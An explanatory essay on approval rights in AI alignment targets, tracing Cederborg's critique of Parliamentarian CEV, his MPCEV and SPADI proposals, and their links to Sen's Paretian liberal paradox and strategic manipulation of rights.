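# Strategic manipulation of rights over preferences that concern oneself

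## What does it mean to have a say over other people's preferences about you?

An approval right is a person's power to decide whether an AI counts other people's preferences about her. The idea is part of a debate about a hypothetical, very powerful AI that would take its goals from the wishes of a large group, perhaps all of humanity, and act on them without further instructions. Many of these wishes are about a person's own life or about shared things such as roads and the climate, but some are about other people. A father wants his daughter to be happy, a woman wants the man next door to give up the drums, and a zealot wants unbelievers to burn. An AI that serves everyone must decide how to treat each of these wishes. If it simply pools them, the person they are about has one voice among billions in setting the AI's goals for her.

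An approval right gives a person a say over whether an AI adopts other people's preferences about her. It applies when the AI takes a preference into its own goals, before it chooses any action, so it differs from control over what happens to her afterwards. The right protects her against hostile majorities and small groups of fanatics, but she can also use it strategically. She may do better by insisting that a decision concerns her when it hardly does, or by refusing something she would gladly accept until somebody pays her. Whether collective choice can withstand such behaviour depends on how the right works.

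### Idealized preferences and a parliament of delegates

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) first proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, and Arbital's wiki entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives his later account. Under CEV, an AI would do what people now alive would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could, could weigh every argument, and knew themselves perfectly. It would act only to the extent that most of these idealized people wanted the same thing. Extrapolating a wish is like bringing lemonade to a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade, because she would have asked for lemonade had she known. The AI would not interfere with people's choice of pizza toppings, since even idealized people would presumably still disagree about them.

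Many disagreements are harder to leave alone than disagreements about pizza. For example, some people think killing animals for food is monstrous, while others want to continue. For such conflicts, Arbital borrows a device that the philosopher Nick Bostrom designed for a different problem, which was how one person should act when she does not know which moral theory is true. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested that she imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability she gives it, and do whatever the delegates decide after bargaining and voting. Someone who gives 90% to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism might then live mostly selfishly but donate some of her income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would trade away their influence on nearly everything else to get that.

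The delegates act as if an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. As Newberry and Ord explain in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), this pretence is meant to keep a majority from ignoring everyone else, as a bloc with 51% of the seats could under ordinary majority voting. If any ballot might decide the outcome, even a large bloc has a reason to bargain with a small one, to dissuade it from voting for options the large bloc would hate. The procedure resembles "random dictator", in which a voter drawn by lot gets her way, except that the delegates can strike deals before they vote.

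PCEV, short for Parliamentarian CEV, extends this parliament from one person's moral doubts to the whole of humanity. Each delegate represents one person's idealized wishes, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI will do. PCEV is attractive because it takes into account how strongly people care, so a small group that cares very much about animals can prevail over a large population that cares only a little about eating them.

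### How a wish to hurt people becomes bargaining power

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Thomas Cederborg, 2023) uses a thought experiment to show that giving weight to the intensity of preferences also gives influence to the wrong people. It generously assumes that every person has a delegate who represents her interests perfectly, so nothing goes wrong in idealizing her wishes or writing them down. The delegates vote once, on what successor AI to build. A small number of people are fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as it can. They sincerely hold the familiar moral conviction that heretics deserve eternal torment, and did not adopt it to gain an advantage.

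The fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless someone offers them something better. They must act as if any ballot could win, so they see a small chance that the maximum punishment wins, which they would gladly exchange for a near-certainty of some lesser punishment. The heretics' delegates must reason about the same lottery, and for them a small chance of the worst thing a powerful AI can devise is terrible. They can remove that chance only by voting for the lesser punishment themselves, so most of them do, and the lesser punishment wins by a landslide.

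A little algebra makes the size of the effect visible. Let p be the fanatics' share of the votes, G the value to a heretic of the future she would like, M the badness of the maximum punishment and L the badness of the lesser one. To keep things simple, suppose the heretics agree among themselves. Without a deal her prospects are worth (1 − p)G − pM. With the deal she gets −L for certain. Her delegate accepts the deal whenever

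L < pM − (1 − p)G.

If the fanatics are one person in a thousand and the maximum punishment is ten thousand times as bad as the good future is good, the right-hand side is about 9. The heretics' delegates will then vote for a punishment nearly nine times as bad as the good future is good, and they will be serving the heretics faithfully when they do. As M grows, so does the L they will accept. The only limit Cederborg finds on the lesser punishment is therefore that the AI must be able to think of something far worse. In his example of a "lesser" punishment, the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic, designed so that she cares about them as much as she can care about anything, and torments them for 10^15 subjective years.

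One commenter under the post objected that the argument works only because it uses such extreme numbers. The commenter called it "Pascal's mugging", in which someone extracts a concession by invoking stakes so vast that even a negligible chance of them outweighs everything else. On this view, a sensible utility function has a lower limit, the two punishments lie close together near it, and the fanatics gain nothing. Cederborg conceded that the heretics would not vote for the lesser punishment if it were already close to the worst possible. But one person in a hundred, or in a thousand, is hardly a negligible chance, and he expects an AI that sets out to horrify a particular person to find something much worse than she could imagine.

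The inequality also suggests that a floor on utility would limit M, and so how bad the agreed punishment can be, without removing the fanatics' advantage. If a harmless minority of the same size failed to reach a deal, the heretics would lose only their chance of the good future. With a hateful minority they would lose a further pM, so its delegates can demand concessions of any kind worth up to that amount. In his replies, Cederborg gives the example of Steve, who wants everybody else punished but will vote for something else in return for a bonus that hurts no one, such as extra influence over what happens to distant galaxies. The more hateful Steve is, the larger his bonus. The effect doesn't require billions of people, since, as another reader remarked, five people dividing cake and spankings would run into it if one of them were a sadist.

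PCEV also favours hateful people within movements that have decent aims. Cederborg imagines two animal-rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who say the same things in public and can't be told apart in a political argument. Todd opposes the suffering of every sentient being. Jeff cares more about moral purity, and once he learns that well-informed people would still choose to eat meat, he wants them punished for it. In PCEV a single Jeff would outweigh many Todds, which undermines the example used to recommend the parliament.

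Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note he added to the Arbital entry in 2023, crediting Cederborg. He explained that the problem arises wherever a hostile person can do far more harm with a given amount of resources than a friendly person can do good. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to make a Hell for everyone but themselves, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. The imaginary lottery is then worth 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01 to everyone else, slightly less than nothing. The other 99% would do better to hand over every resource in exchange for peace, so the 1% can "steal the entire future". Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start the negotiation from a random dictator, and added that people who cannot reliably spot such a flaw, himself possibly included, are not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. His concession covers only the starting point of the negotiation,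 not any particular replacement for it.

The flaw went unnoticed for years partly because the parliament works well enough for its original purpose, weighing moral theories. Few people give credence to a moral theory on which a rival theory must suffer as much as possible. But Cederborg (2025) points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that, among billions of people, some are bound to want other people to suffer as much as possible.

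### The modified rule

The most obvious fix is to replace the imagined lottery with majority rule. This takes power away from a tiny group of fanatics, but it gives unlimited power to any majority that sticks together. Cederborg describes a bloc of 51% whose members agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49%. In ordinary politics such a bloc would hold back, because oppressing half the country risks a civil war. With an obedient and all-powerful AI, the bloc could oppress the others at no risk to itself, so even a mild preference would be enough.

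A second repair keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, meaning changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. This rules out torturing heretics, but Cederborg argues that it also rules out everything else. Whatever a powerful AI does or refrains from doing, somebody among billions will consider it a change for the worse, so the delegates would have nothing to vote for. The rule in effect lets each person block any outcome she dislikes, including those that concern only other people's lives.

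Cederborg's own repair is narrower. He calls the modified system MPCEV, and his 2023 post states its rule for an ordinary person named Steve. If a preference is about Steve, MPCEV takes it into account only if one of two conditions holds:

1. the preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being, or
2. Steve would approve of MPCEV's taking it into account.

The same rule applies to everyone, so Steve gets no special treatment. The fanatics' wish for the maximum punishment is about each heretic individually. MPCEV excludes it because it does not come from concern for any heretic's well-being and no heretic would approve of it. The fanatics keep their delegates and their other wishes, but the delegates can no longer vote for the maximum punishment. The term pM therefore drops out of the heretics' calculation and the right-hand side of the inequality becomes negative, so no punishment, however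 light, is worth accepting. This result does not depend on persuading the fanatics or knowing how many there are.

The first condition lets in some preferences without the consent of the person they are about. A sister's wish that Steve live a long and healthy life counts whether he likes it or not, so an approval right under MPCEV is not a full veto over what others may want for him. The second condition lets in preferences that have nothing to do with his welfare but do not bother him, such as a rival's wish to beat him at chess. The rule does not define its main terms. Cederborg says that any common-sense reading of them will stop the fanatics, which seems right, since torture is a very clear case. The case of the woman who wants her neighbour to give up the drums is less clear, because her wish is about both him and the quiet in her own flat.

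MPCEV is one of many designs that would work in this way. Cederborg calls their shared feature Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence, or SPADI. An alignment target, the goal at which designers aim an AI, has this feature if it gives each person meaningful influence over the adoption of preferences that refer to her. He puts the safeguard at this stage because he doubts that a later one would work. A clever AI that already wants to hurt Steve will find ways around the constraints on its actions, so what matters most to Steve is which preferences about him the AI adopts. If a large group decides this without him, he has no particular reason to expect those preferences to be friendly.

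Cederborg claims that SPADI is necessary for safety but not sufficient. He also admits that for many proposals, nobody will be able to tell whether they have it. The feature is therefore mainly useful for ruling proposals out, since one that clearly lacks it is dangerous whatever its other merits. By "necessary" he means necessary from the point of view of an ordinary individual with no special influence over the project. He concedes that this would not persuade someone who hates everyone, or someone who wants a powerful AI launched soon and does not care which. He also argues that an AI with SPADI cannot be one that does what the group wants. His example is a man who cracks his knuckles, a habit everyone else would like to cure him of.

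A commenter on the 2025 article raised a practical objection: the first very capable systems are unlikely to have such targets, because their builders will prefer an AI that follows their instructions. Cederborg replied that an obedient AI may be only a stage on the way, and Arbital recommends CEV for a project's second advanced AI, after a more limited first one. The question may therefore still arise, though not necessarily soon. The logic of the right applies either way, because any system that weighs many people's wishes about one another will face some version of the same choice.

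### When people are no longer sincere

The thought experiment assumes that everybody is honest. The fanatics really want what they say they want, and each delegate knows the person she represents perfectly, so there is no difficulty in establishing whether Steve "would approve" of something, as MPCEV requires. These assumptions strengthen the argument against PCEV, since the disaster occurs even though everybody is honest. They support MPCEV less, because a rule can protect sincere people from each other and still fail once Steve knows the rule and chooses his words accordingly.

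Newberry and Ord note in a footnote that most voting systems give voters an incentive to misrepresent their preferences. The inventor of an imaginary parliament can set this problem aside, just as she can stipulate that the delegates never find out how their votes are really settled. In a real parliament, they add, the members would eventually see through that deception. A system that has to ask living people what they want, or guess it from what they do, likewise cannot stipulate that they are honest or that they don't understand the rules.

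Ana, Ben and Chloe share a flat and have to agree on a temperature. Ana wants 20 degrees, while Ben and Chloe each want 17. In the study of collective choice, a *decision rule* is a procedure that turns what people say they want into a result, such as "take the average of the three numbers". If Ana expects the others to say 17, she can say 26 to make the average exactly 20. A *misreport* like this is a false statement of one's preferences made to change the outcome. A decision rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. "Take the middle number" is strategy-proof here, provided that each person likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite. Whether Ana says 26 or 60, the middle number is still 17.

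Now suppose the thermostat is set to 15 and stays there unless they agree to change it. Fifteen degrees is the *default outcome*, the result if they reach no decision. Moving to 17 would be a Pareto improvement, since all three would be more comfortable. If the thermostat stays at 15 whenever Ben says no, Ben has a *veto*, the power to block a decision on his own. He can use it because he dislikes the proposal, but he can also block a proposal he likes to get Chloe to take over his share of the washing-up.

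An approval right lets its holder veto the inclusion of a preference about her in the AI's goals. The AI's decision rule then determines which action it takes. The holder can try to manipulate that choice in four ways. She can exaggerate a scope claim, which is a claim that a given preference or decision concerns her and so falls under her right. She can misreport what she wants or approves of. She can become a holdout, withholding consent to get better terms. Or she can use blackmail, threatening to do something she would not otherwise want to do in order to extract a concession.

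## Do such rights clash with unanimous wishes even when everyone is honest?

These four manoeuvres all require someone to act strategically, but individual rights can keep people from something they all want even when everyone is honest. Measuring the harm from strategy therefore means subtracting the harm that occurs without it. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, have argued about the honest case since 1970.

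### One book and two readers

The economist Amartya Sen started from a familiar complaint about majority rule. If you would like pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most people would rather see them white. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, asked whether a rule for collective choice could protect a few such matters and still respect people's wishes whenever they all agree. He set three conditions:

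1. *Unrestricted domain.* The rule must work for any preferences people might have, provided that each person ranks the outcomes consistently.
2. *The Pareto principle.* If everyone prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y.
3. *Minimal liberalism.* At least two people are each *decisive* over at least one pair of outcomes, which means that society ranks the pair as that person does, whatever anyone else thinks.

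The third condition is very weak, since it gives each of two people a say over a single pair of outcomes. The two outcomes should differ only in something private to that person, such as the colour of her walls. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, state the requirement in terms of choice: if she strictly prefers x to y, society must not choose y when x is available. Sen proved that no rule can meet all three conditions without sometimes ranking outcomes in a circle.

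His example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either one of them reads it or nobody does. Prude thinks the book indecent and wants nobody to read it, but if somebody must, she would rather read it herself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would like it even more if Prude had to.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
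| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Lewd is decisive over whether he reads the book or nobody does, and he prefers to read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". Prude is decisive over whether she reads it or nobody does, and she prefers that nobody does, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". Both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto principle ranks it higher. The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome the rule picks, another available outcome ranks above it. If the rule follows only the two rights, Lewd reads the book, although both would have preferred Prude to read it.

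The same argument works without the book. Suppose that one person is decisive over x and y and another over z and w, where all four outcomes are different. Let the first person rank them w, x, y, z from best to worst, let the second rank them y, z, w, x, and let everyone else share one of these rankings. Then x beats y by the first person's right, y beats z unanimously, z beats w by the second person's right, and w beats x unanimously, which completes a circle. If the two pairs have one outcome in common, as they do with the book, the circle has three steps. If the two pairs are the same, the rights conflict whenever the two people disagree about that pair.

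Nobody in these examples lies or holds out for anything. Saari and Petron, in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, attribute the clash to information the rule discards. Lewd alone decides between "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads", so the rule discards Prude's ranking of that pair, and it likewise discards Lewd's ranking of Prude's pair. The rest of each person's ranking could also come from someone with circular preferences, so the rule treats people with consistent preferences the same as people with circular ones. An approval right also discards what other people want for its holder, so it can produce the same clash.

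### Two shirts

Sen's proof needs both rights and a unanimous wish. Allan Gibbard showed in 1974 that slightly stronger rights can clash with each other even without a unanimous wish. Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, illustrates this with two people, here called Mia and Noor, who each own a white shirt and a blue one. Each has the right to choose her own shirt, so she is decisive over any two outcomes that differ only in what she wears. Suppose Mia wants to match Noor, while Noor wants to look different from Mia.

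| Mia wears | Noor wears | Who has a right against this outcome | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | Noor | Noor in blue |
| White | Blue | Mia | Mia in blue |
| Blue | Blue | Noor | Noor in white |
| Blue | White | Mia | Mia in white |

Each of the four possible outcomes violates at least one woman's right, so no rule can choose an outcome that respects both women's rights.

Mia's wish is arguably not about her own shirt, since it depends on Noor's. Suppose the right protects only people who prefer one colour for themselves whatever the other wears. Mia now likes herself in white and Noor likes herself in blue, so their rights no longer conflict. But suppose also that Mia hates blue on Noor more than she likes white on herself, and that Noor hates white on Mia more than she likes blue on herself. Free choice puts Mia in white and Noor in blue, although both would prefer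 the reverse, so the rights again clash with a unanimous wish. As Peleg notes, this second paradox of Gibbard's is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by serving herself whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

### Leaving nosy preferences out

Rights block a unanimous wish only when someone has *nosy preferences*, preferences about how another person lives in matters thought to be that person's own. If Prude and Lewd cared only about their own reading, there would be no circle. The most direct reply to Sen is therefore to stop counting nosy preferences, or at least the worst of them.

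There are good reasons to do so apart from the paradox. The legal scholar Howard Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, takes up the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a majority so prejudiced that it finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. If all satisfaction counts, enough prejudice can justify removing the minority. The utilitarian R. M. Hare thought such cases unrealistic because no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang answers that even if the intensity stayed the same, the result would reverse with enough Nazis and few enough Jews. He would exclude racist and malicious preferences from the calculation. Cederborg's MPCEV is a milder filter of this type because it makes exceptions for approval and concern.

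However, filtering the preferences settles the dispute over the book without reconciling rights with unanimous wishes. Once the rule ignores what Prude and Lewd want for each other, Lewd reads the book, although both would prefer that Prude read it. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, whom Chang sets out to answer, regard this as a decisive objection to every principle of fairness that gives weight to anything besides people's welfare, because whoever holds one must sometimes favour a rule that leaves everybody worse off. Sen concluded instead that the Pareto principle cannot be a universal rule. The example makes his position easier to accept, since Prude and Lewd agree only on which of them should suffer the other's interference. In 1970 he also hoped that people might come to respect each other's personal choices. That solution relies on people changing their preferences, so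 it gives up on finding a rule that works for any preferences.

Saari and Petron restrict the rights rather than the preferences. They measure how strongly a person opposes an outcome by how many other outcomes she ranks between it and the alternative. Lewd ranks "Lewd reads" directly above "nobody reads". Prude ranks these two the other way round, with "Prude reads" in between, so his choice harms her strongly. Her choice harms him strongly too. Saari and Petron prove that in every circle of Sen's kind each person suffers at least one such harm, and that the circles disappear if a person is decisive only when nobody else strongly objects. They compare this limit to noise laws, which the authorities enforce only when somebody minds enough to complain.

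Under Saari and Petron's solution, Lewd's right depends on which other outcomes are possible. If the only options are that Lewd reads the book or nobody does, no other option falls between the two in Prude's ranking, so Lewd may read it. If Prude reading it is also an option, Lewd loses his right, although nothing about his own reading has changed. A right that gives way to strong objections also offers the least protection against the people who object most, such as the fanatics in Cederborg's thought experiment. Sen had already answered a more extreme version of the idea from the economists Hillinger and Lapham, who saw no presumption in favour of freedom wherever one person's choice affects another's welfare. In his 1971 reply, also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, he called this liberalism an "empty box", because it protects a choice only so long as nobody else objects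 to it. Saari and Petron's version protects somewhat more, since mild objections do not count, but still much less than most people want from a right.

### Letting people waive their rights

Prude might do better not to insist on her right. If she refuses to read the book, Lewd will read it, which she likes least of all. She would gladly promise to read it if he does not. Under Gibbard's rule, a person's right lapses if using it would lead, through other people's rights and unanimous preferences, to something she likes no better than what she gave up. Prude's right to put "nobody reads" above "Prude reads" leads, through Lewd's right, to "Lewd reads", so it lapses, while Lewd's right stays in force. This removes the cycle, and Prude reads the book, which both prefer to Lewd reading it. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, points out that Gibbard reached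 this result by reformulating the principle of liberalism so that it no longer conflicts with Sen's other conditions.

Chang defends the same solution as a natural part of liberalism, since people ordinarily may give up what is theirs. In his theory a principle of fairness operates only when it protects someone who is willing to invoke it, so it can never make everyone worse off. He admits that the resulting measures of social welfare violate some conditions that theorists like to impose, but he considers those conditions too strict. A more serious problem is that Prude no longer fully controls a right that lapses automatically. Gibbard's rule waives it for her when everyone's rankings imply that she would be wise to waive it, and this depends on those rankings being true. The economist Roy Gardner questioned in 1980 whether such arrangements work when people act strategically, as did Gekker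 (1992) in *On the strategic inconsistency of the meta-rights approach*.

### Rights as things people may do

A third group of critics thinks that Sen misdescribed what a right is. Sugden's *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985) traces this complaint to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued in 1974 that people exercise their rights first, which settles some features of the world, and society then chooses among what is left. On this view, rights do not rank outcomes. My right to choose my shirt means that I may put on either shirt and nobody may stop me, but it does not guarantee that I will like how the two of us look together.

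Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura formalized this view in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992) using *game forms*. A game form lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of each combination of actions, without reference to anyone's preferences. In the shirt example, the game form is two women getting dressed in separate rooms. Suppose both come out in white. This violates Noor's right by Sen's standard, since she would rather have worn blue, but it violates no right by the game-form standard, because she was free to wear blue and simply guessed wrong about the other woman's shirt. The game-form standard seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by freedom to dress as they like.

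The order of moves matters, however. If Noor may look at Mia's shirt before choosing her own, each woman still picks her own colour, but Peleg shows that Noor can now also make sure that the colours differ, or that they match. Anyone who defines a right as a set of permitted actions must therefore also say who moves first and what each person can see.

Game forms make Gibbard's first paradox harmless, since some outcome always occurs and nobody's right rules it out. But rights can still conflict with unanimous wishes. If Prude and Lewd each decide freely whether to read the book, she declines and he accepts, though both would prefer that she read it instead of him. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, stress that supporters of game forms never claimed to remove this conflict, and that later work found several versions of Sen's impossibility in the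 game-form framework.

They also give an example of what the framework leaves open, in which a smoker and a non-smoker share a train compartment. One set of rules allows the smoker to light up and the other passenger to leave. Another allows him to smoke only with her permission. Given the same honest preferences, he ends up smoking alone under the first set of rules, and the air stays clean under the second. Both sets of rules are valid game forms, and Sen replied to his critics that everything depends on how society decides which actions to permit.

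An approval right seems to fit the framework fairly well, because its holder may approve or refuse regardless of her preferences. But Mia puts on her own shirt, whereas an AI of the kind Cederborg discusses chooses the whole outcome, including parts that people now decide for themselves. If the AI also decides what Mia wears, her freedom to dress herself is worth little. Limiting the outcomes the AI may choose, which is how Sen understood rights, protects her better.

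### Dave's knuckles

Cederborg claims that an AI with the SPADI feature cannot be one that does what the group wants. His example is Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to remain the kind of person who likes doing it. Everyone else wants him changed. An AI that takes its goals from all of them, including Dave, can alter him so that he no longer likes it.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* rules out the usual ways to avoid the clash. The alteration has no side effects, and nobody regards it as a violation of Dave's rights. People agree about everything else, such as how much each of them should receive. They also agree that everyone feels equally strongly about the knuckles, so Dave's preference cannot prevail by being stronger. No one has any preference about individual autonomy, or about whether the AI should do what the group wants. Everybody, including Dave, accepts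 that the group's will is to stop the habit. An AI that leaves Dave alone is therefore not doing what the group wants, and an AI that alters him has adopted a preference about him over which he had no influence, so no design can belong to both classes.

This shows that the two classes are distinct, but not how often they would behave differently. Real people do care about autonomy, and a group that cared about it enough would want its AI to leave Dave in peace. Cederborg answers this sort of point by saying that two designs are not the same just because they sometimes act alike. For example, if everybody cared only about cheesecake, an AI built to maximise cheesecake would also do what the group wanted.

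Dave's case resembles Sen's in that an individual's claim over his own life conflicts with what other people want for him, even when everyone is honest. But the conflict is simpler, because Sen needed two right-holders and a wish that they share, whereas here there is one right-holder, and he objects. Altering Dave would make him worse off by his own lights, so it is not a Pareto improvement and the Pareto principle does not apply. His case is much closer to that of the man with the pink walls, whose neighbours outvote him, than to that of Prude and Lewd. An AI that refuses to alter Dave overrides the wishes of nearly everyone, and many people will think that rights exist for this purpose.

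The case becomes as hard as Sen's only when a second person is involved. Suppose Erin hums, and she and Dave each value their own habit but would give it up to be rid of the other's. Everyone else wants both habits gone. Dave and Erin each do better to refuse, whatever the other does, because refusing preserves their own habit and doesn't affect the other's. If the AI treats both refusals as final, the humming and the cracking continue, even though everyone, including Dave and Erin, would prefer both to stop. But influence over which preferences an AI adopts need not be as rigid as Sen's decisiveness. If Dave may approve on condition that Erin does, and vice versa, two honest people can get rid of both habits without either having to give up a right without getting anything in return.

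## Who decides which preferences concern a person?

Few decisions concern one person as plainly as Dave's knuckles concern Dave or Erin's humming concerns Erin. A road matters both to the people who would drive on it and to the man whose bedroom it would pass, and an approval right gives each of them a reason to insist that the road is their concern. People will probably argue first about which decisions the right covers, because winning that argument may be enough to get the outcome they want.

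### A road and a drum kit

Suppose that an AI adds up the preferences it has adopted and builds a road if the total is positive. The road is worth +3 to Ann, +3 to Bo and −4 to Steve, who would live beside it. The total is +2, so the AI would build it. Steve then makes a scope claim, arguing that the road concerns him and that Ann's and Bo's wishes for it are therefore wishes about how he should live. They don't want the road for the sake of his well-being, and he doesn't approve of the AI counting their wishes, so the AI discards them. Only his −4 is left, so the AI doesn't build the road. Steve has avoided a loss of 4 by imposing a loss of 6 on Ann and Bo. If a thousand people had wanted the road as much as Ann does, the same claim would have made them lose 3,000 in total.

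Ann and Bo can do the same to Steve. If the road concerns all three, a preference about it counts only when the other two approve. Ann and Bo will approve each other's preferences and reject Steve's. The result then depends on who makes a claim and on the default outcome.

| Who claims that the road concerns them | Preferences left | Result if the default is no road | Result if the default is a road |
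|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | +3, +3, −4 | Road | Road |
| Only Steve | −4 | No road | No road |
| Only Ann and Bo | +3, +3 | Road | Road |
| All three | None | No road | Road |

Making a claim never hurts the person who makes it, whatever the others do, and sometimes gets her what she wants, so all three will make one. No preference then counts, and the default stands however much anyone wants the road. That suits Steve if the default is no road, and Ann and Bo if it is a road.

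Nobody here has lied about what the road is worth to them. Steve's claim may even be true in a sense, since he would hear the traffic all night. But he treats "this decision affects me" as if it meant "your preference is about me". The rule in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* covers only preferences about a person, and Ann may never have thought about Steve.

People can also narrow the set of preferences that someone else can refuse. Suppose Steve's drumming is worth +2 to him and −3 to Bo, his next-door neighbor. If both preferences count, the total is −1 and the AI stops the drumming. If the AI treats Bo's preference as one about Steve, Steve can refuse it and keep playing. Bo can still get his preference counted by presenting it as concern for Steve's hearing, which MPCEV takes into account without Steve's approval, or by saying that he wants quiet and has nothing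 against Steve. Either description restores the −3, and the AI stops the drumming.

The wish for quiet may be genuine. If Bo would be just as happy with a soundproof wall, his wish is about noise. The concern for Steve's hearing is easier to doubt. If Bo is still unhappy after Steve buys good earplugs, he probably wasn't worried about Steve's hearing. Asking Bo about these cases helps to separate his motives, but only if he answers truthfully.

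People far worse than Bo could use the exception for concern. An inquisitor can sincerely believe that pain in this life will save a heretic from eternal pain, so somebody has to decide what counts as well-being. If the heretic decides, the exception adds little to her power of approval, and the sister who wants Steve to live a long and healthy life needs his agreement after all. If somebody else decides, that person can admit wishes that the heretic hates. Common sense rules out torture, but it is much less settled on whether a neighbour may want a man to drum less for his own good.

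### Why not give people control over outcomes?

Cederborg rejects the simpler protection of giving each person a veto over anything the AI does that matters enough to her, because such vetoes contradict one another. Suppose Steve cares intensely about how an AI treats a certain historical monument, and other people care just as intensely but want it treated differently. The AI cannot give all of them control. Influence over preference adoption avoids this conflict because a monument isn't a person, so nobody's approval right covers wishes about it. The AI can adopt all of these wishes and weigh them. Cederborg accepts the drawback that Steve may hate the result so much that he wishes nobody had built the AI.

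A rule that permits only Pareto improvements in effect gives each person a veto over outcomes. One reader of *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* doubted that this rules out every action, and gave an example in which nine heretics and one fanatic each have a cake and a machine can make twenty more. The fanatic values each cake he gets as much as he dislikes each cake a heretic gets. If each heretic receives one more cake and the fanatic receives eleven, he gains 11 − 9 = 2, and all ten people are better off. Pareto improvements are therefore still possible when some people are spiteful, as long as they can be compensated for what others gain.

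Cederborg replied with the example of a man called Bob, who believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics. Bob thinks a world run by an AI that neglects this duty is worse than a world without one, and no amount of cake would change his mind. If even one heretic objects to being punished, every possible AI is worse than no AI for at least one of them, Bob or the heretic. The reader then suggested a different baseline, in which the AI already exists but does nothing, so that Bob could no longer complain about its existence. Cederborg answered that someone else might not think an inert machine was in charge of anything, and would be outraged only when it acted.

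The deadlock can also arise without hatred. Cederborg imagines two devotees of ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose. Builders once used the stones of a Middle Kingdom temple to make a New Kingdom temple, which was later destroyed as well. Intef thinks anyone who can must use the stones to rebuild the older temple, while Ahmose thinks the same about the newer one. Each would rather have no AI than one that fails in this duty. Neither demand is hostile, hard to meet, or about a living person, but together they rule out every action.

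The argument needs only two people with incompatible demands who would still refuse any compensation after idealization. The reader doubted that such convictions would survive it, and some probably wouldn't, but it would be odd to assume that no such pair would remain among eight billion people. Under a rule about adoption, by contrast, the AI can take both men's wishes into account and rebuild one temple, which disappoints one of them.

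The difference is a matter of logic. Leave aside the exception for concern, and let A(p) be the set of people whom a preference p is about. The rule is then

the AI adopts p if and only if everyone in A(p) approves.

Approval rights produce exactly one list of adopted preferences, whatever people approve or refuse. The list may be short or empty, but it cannot contradict itself. Vetoes over outcomes contradict each other if they rule out every possible future, since one future has to happen. This happened with Mia and Noor's shirts. If they held approval rights instead, Mia could refuse Noor's wish that they look different, Noor could refuse Mia's wish that they match, and the AI would disregard both wishes.

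### Preferences about many people at once

The logic guarantees consistency only because it allows the AI to end up with nothing. Many ordinary wishes concern a large number of people, such as a wish that everybody in the village drive on the left. If each of a thousand villagers independently has a 99% chance of approving, the chance that all of them approve is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. With billions of people, the chance is practically zero.

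Weaker requirements also have problems. If one person's approval were enough, a single eccentric could approve of the torment of all heretics on behalf of the rest. If a majority's approval were enough, the bloc of 51% would regain control.

Cederborg's best reply is to split such wishes so that each person strikes out only the part about her, as the heretics do with the fanatics' wish under MPCEV. But some wishes can't be split. If Steve strikes out his half of a wish that he and Ann should marry, what remains is a wish that Ann should marry nobody in particular. A wish that no one may earn more than ten times as much as anyone else can't be split either, because it compares people. In these cases the AI must either let one refusal cancel the whole wish or ignore the refusal.

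Cederborg's argument therefore still partly holds. Approval rights never contradict each other, but refusals can leave the AI without any adopted preference on a question. The default outcome then occurs, much as it does when no action is a Pareto improvement. This happens less often than under the Pareto rule, because wishes about temples, galaxies and people's own lives remain. How much less often depends on how broadly the AI interprets "about".

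### Four tests

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may consider interfering with a person's conduct once it "affects prejudicially the interests of others". Society has no business interfering while the conduct affects only that person, or affects others only if they choose to be affected. This rule gives sensible answers to the cases so far. Steve's drumming is open to discussion because Bo has an interest in sleeping. Dave's knuckle-cracking is his own business because other people merely dislike it.

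It is hard to keep mere dislike from counting as an effect. The philosopher C. L. Ten points out in The Victorian Web's *The Traditional Interpretation* that an act other people abhor affects them immediately, so hardly any significant act affects the agent alone. Mill's disciple John Morley proposed to ignore remote effects, along with the useful things a man leaves undone while he amuses himself. Ten finds this inadequate because disgust is not remote, but he thinks Mill clearly would not have counted it. In another chapter, The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, he warns that treating every thwarted desire as a harm would leave minorities at the mercy of a prejudiced majority, as in Williams's example. Mill's test needs a list of interests that deserve protection. Bo would want the list to include peace and quiet, while Steve would want it to include music, so whoever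 writes it has most of the power.

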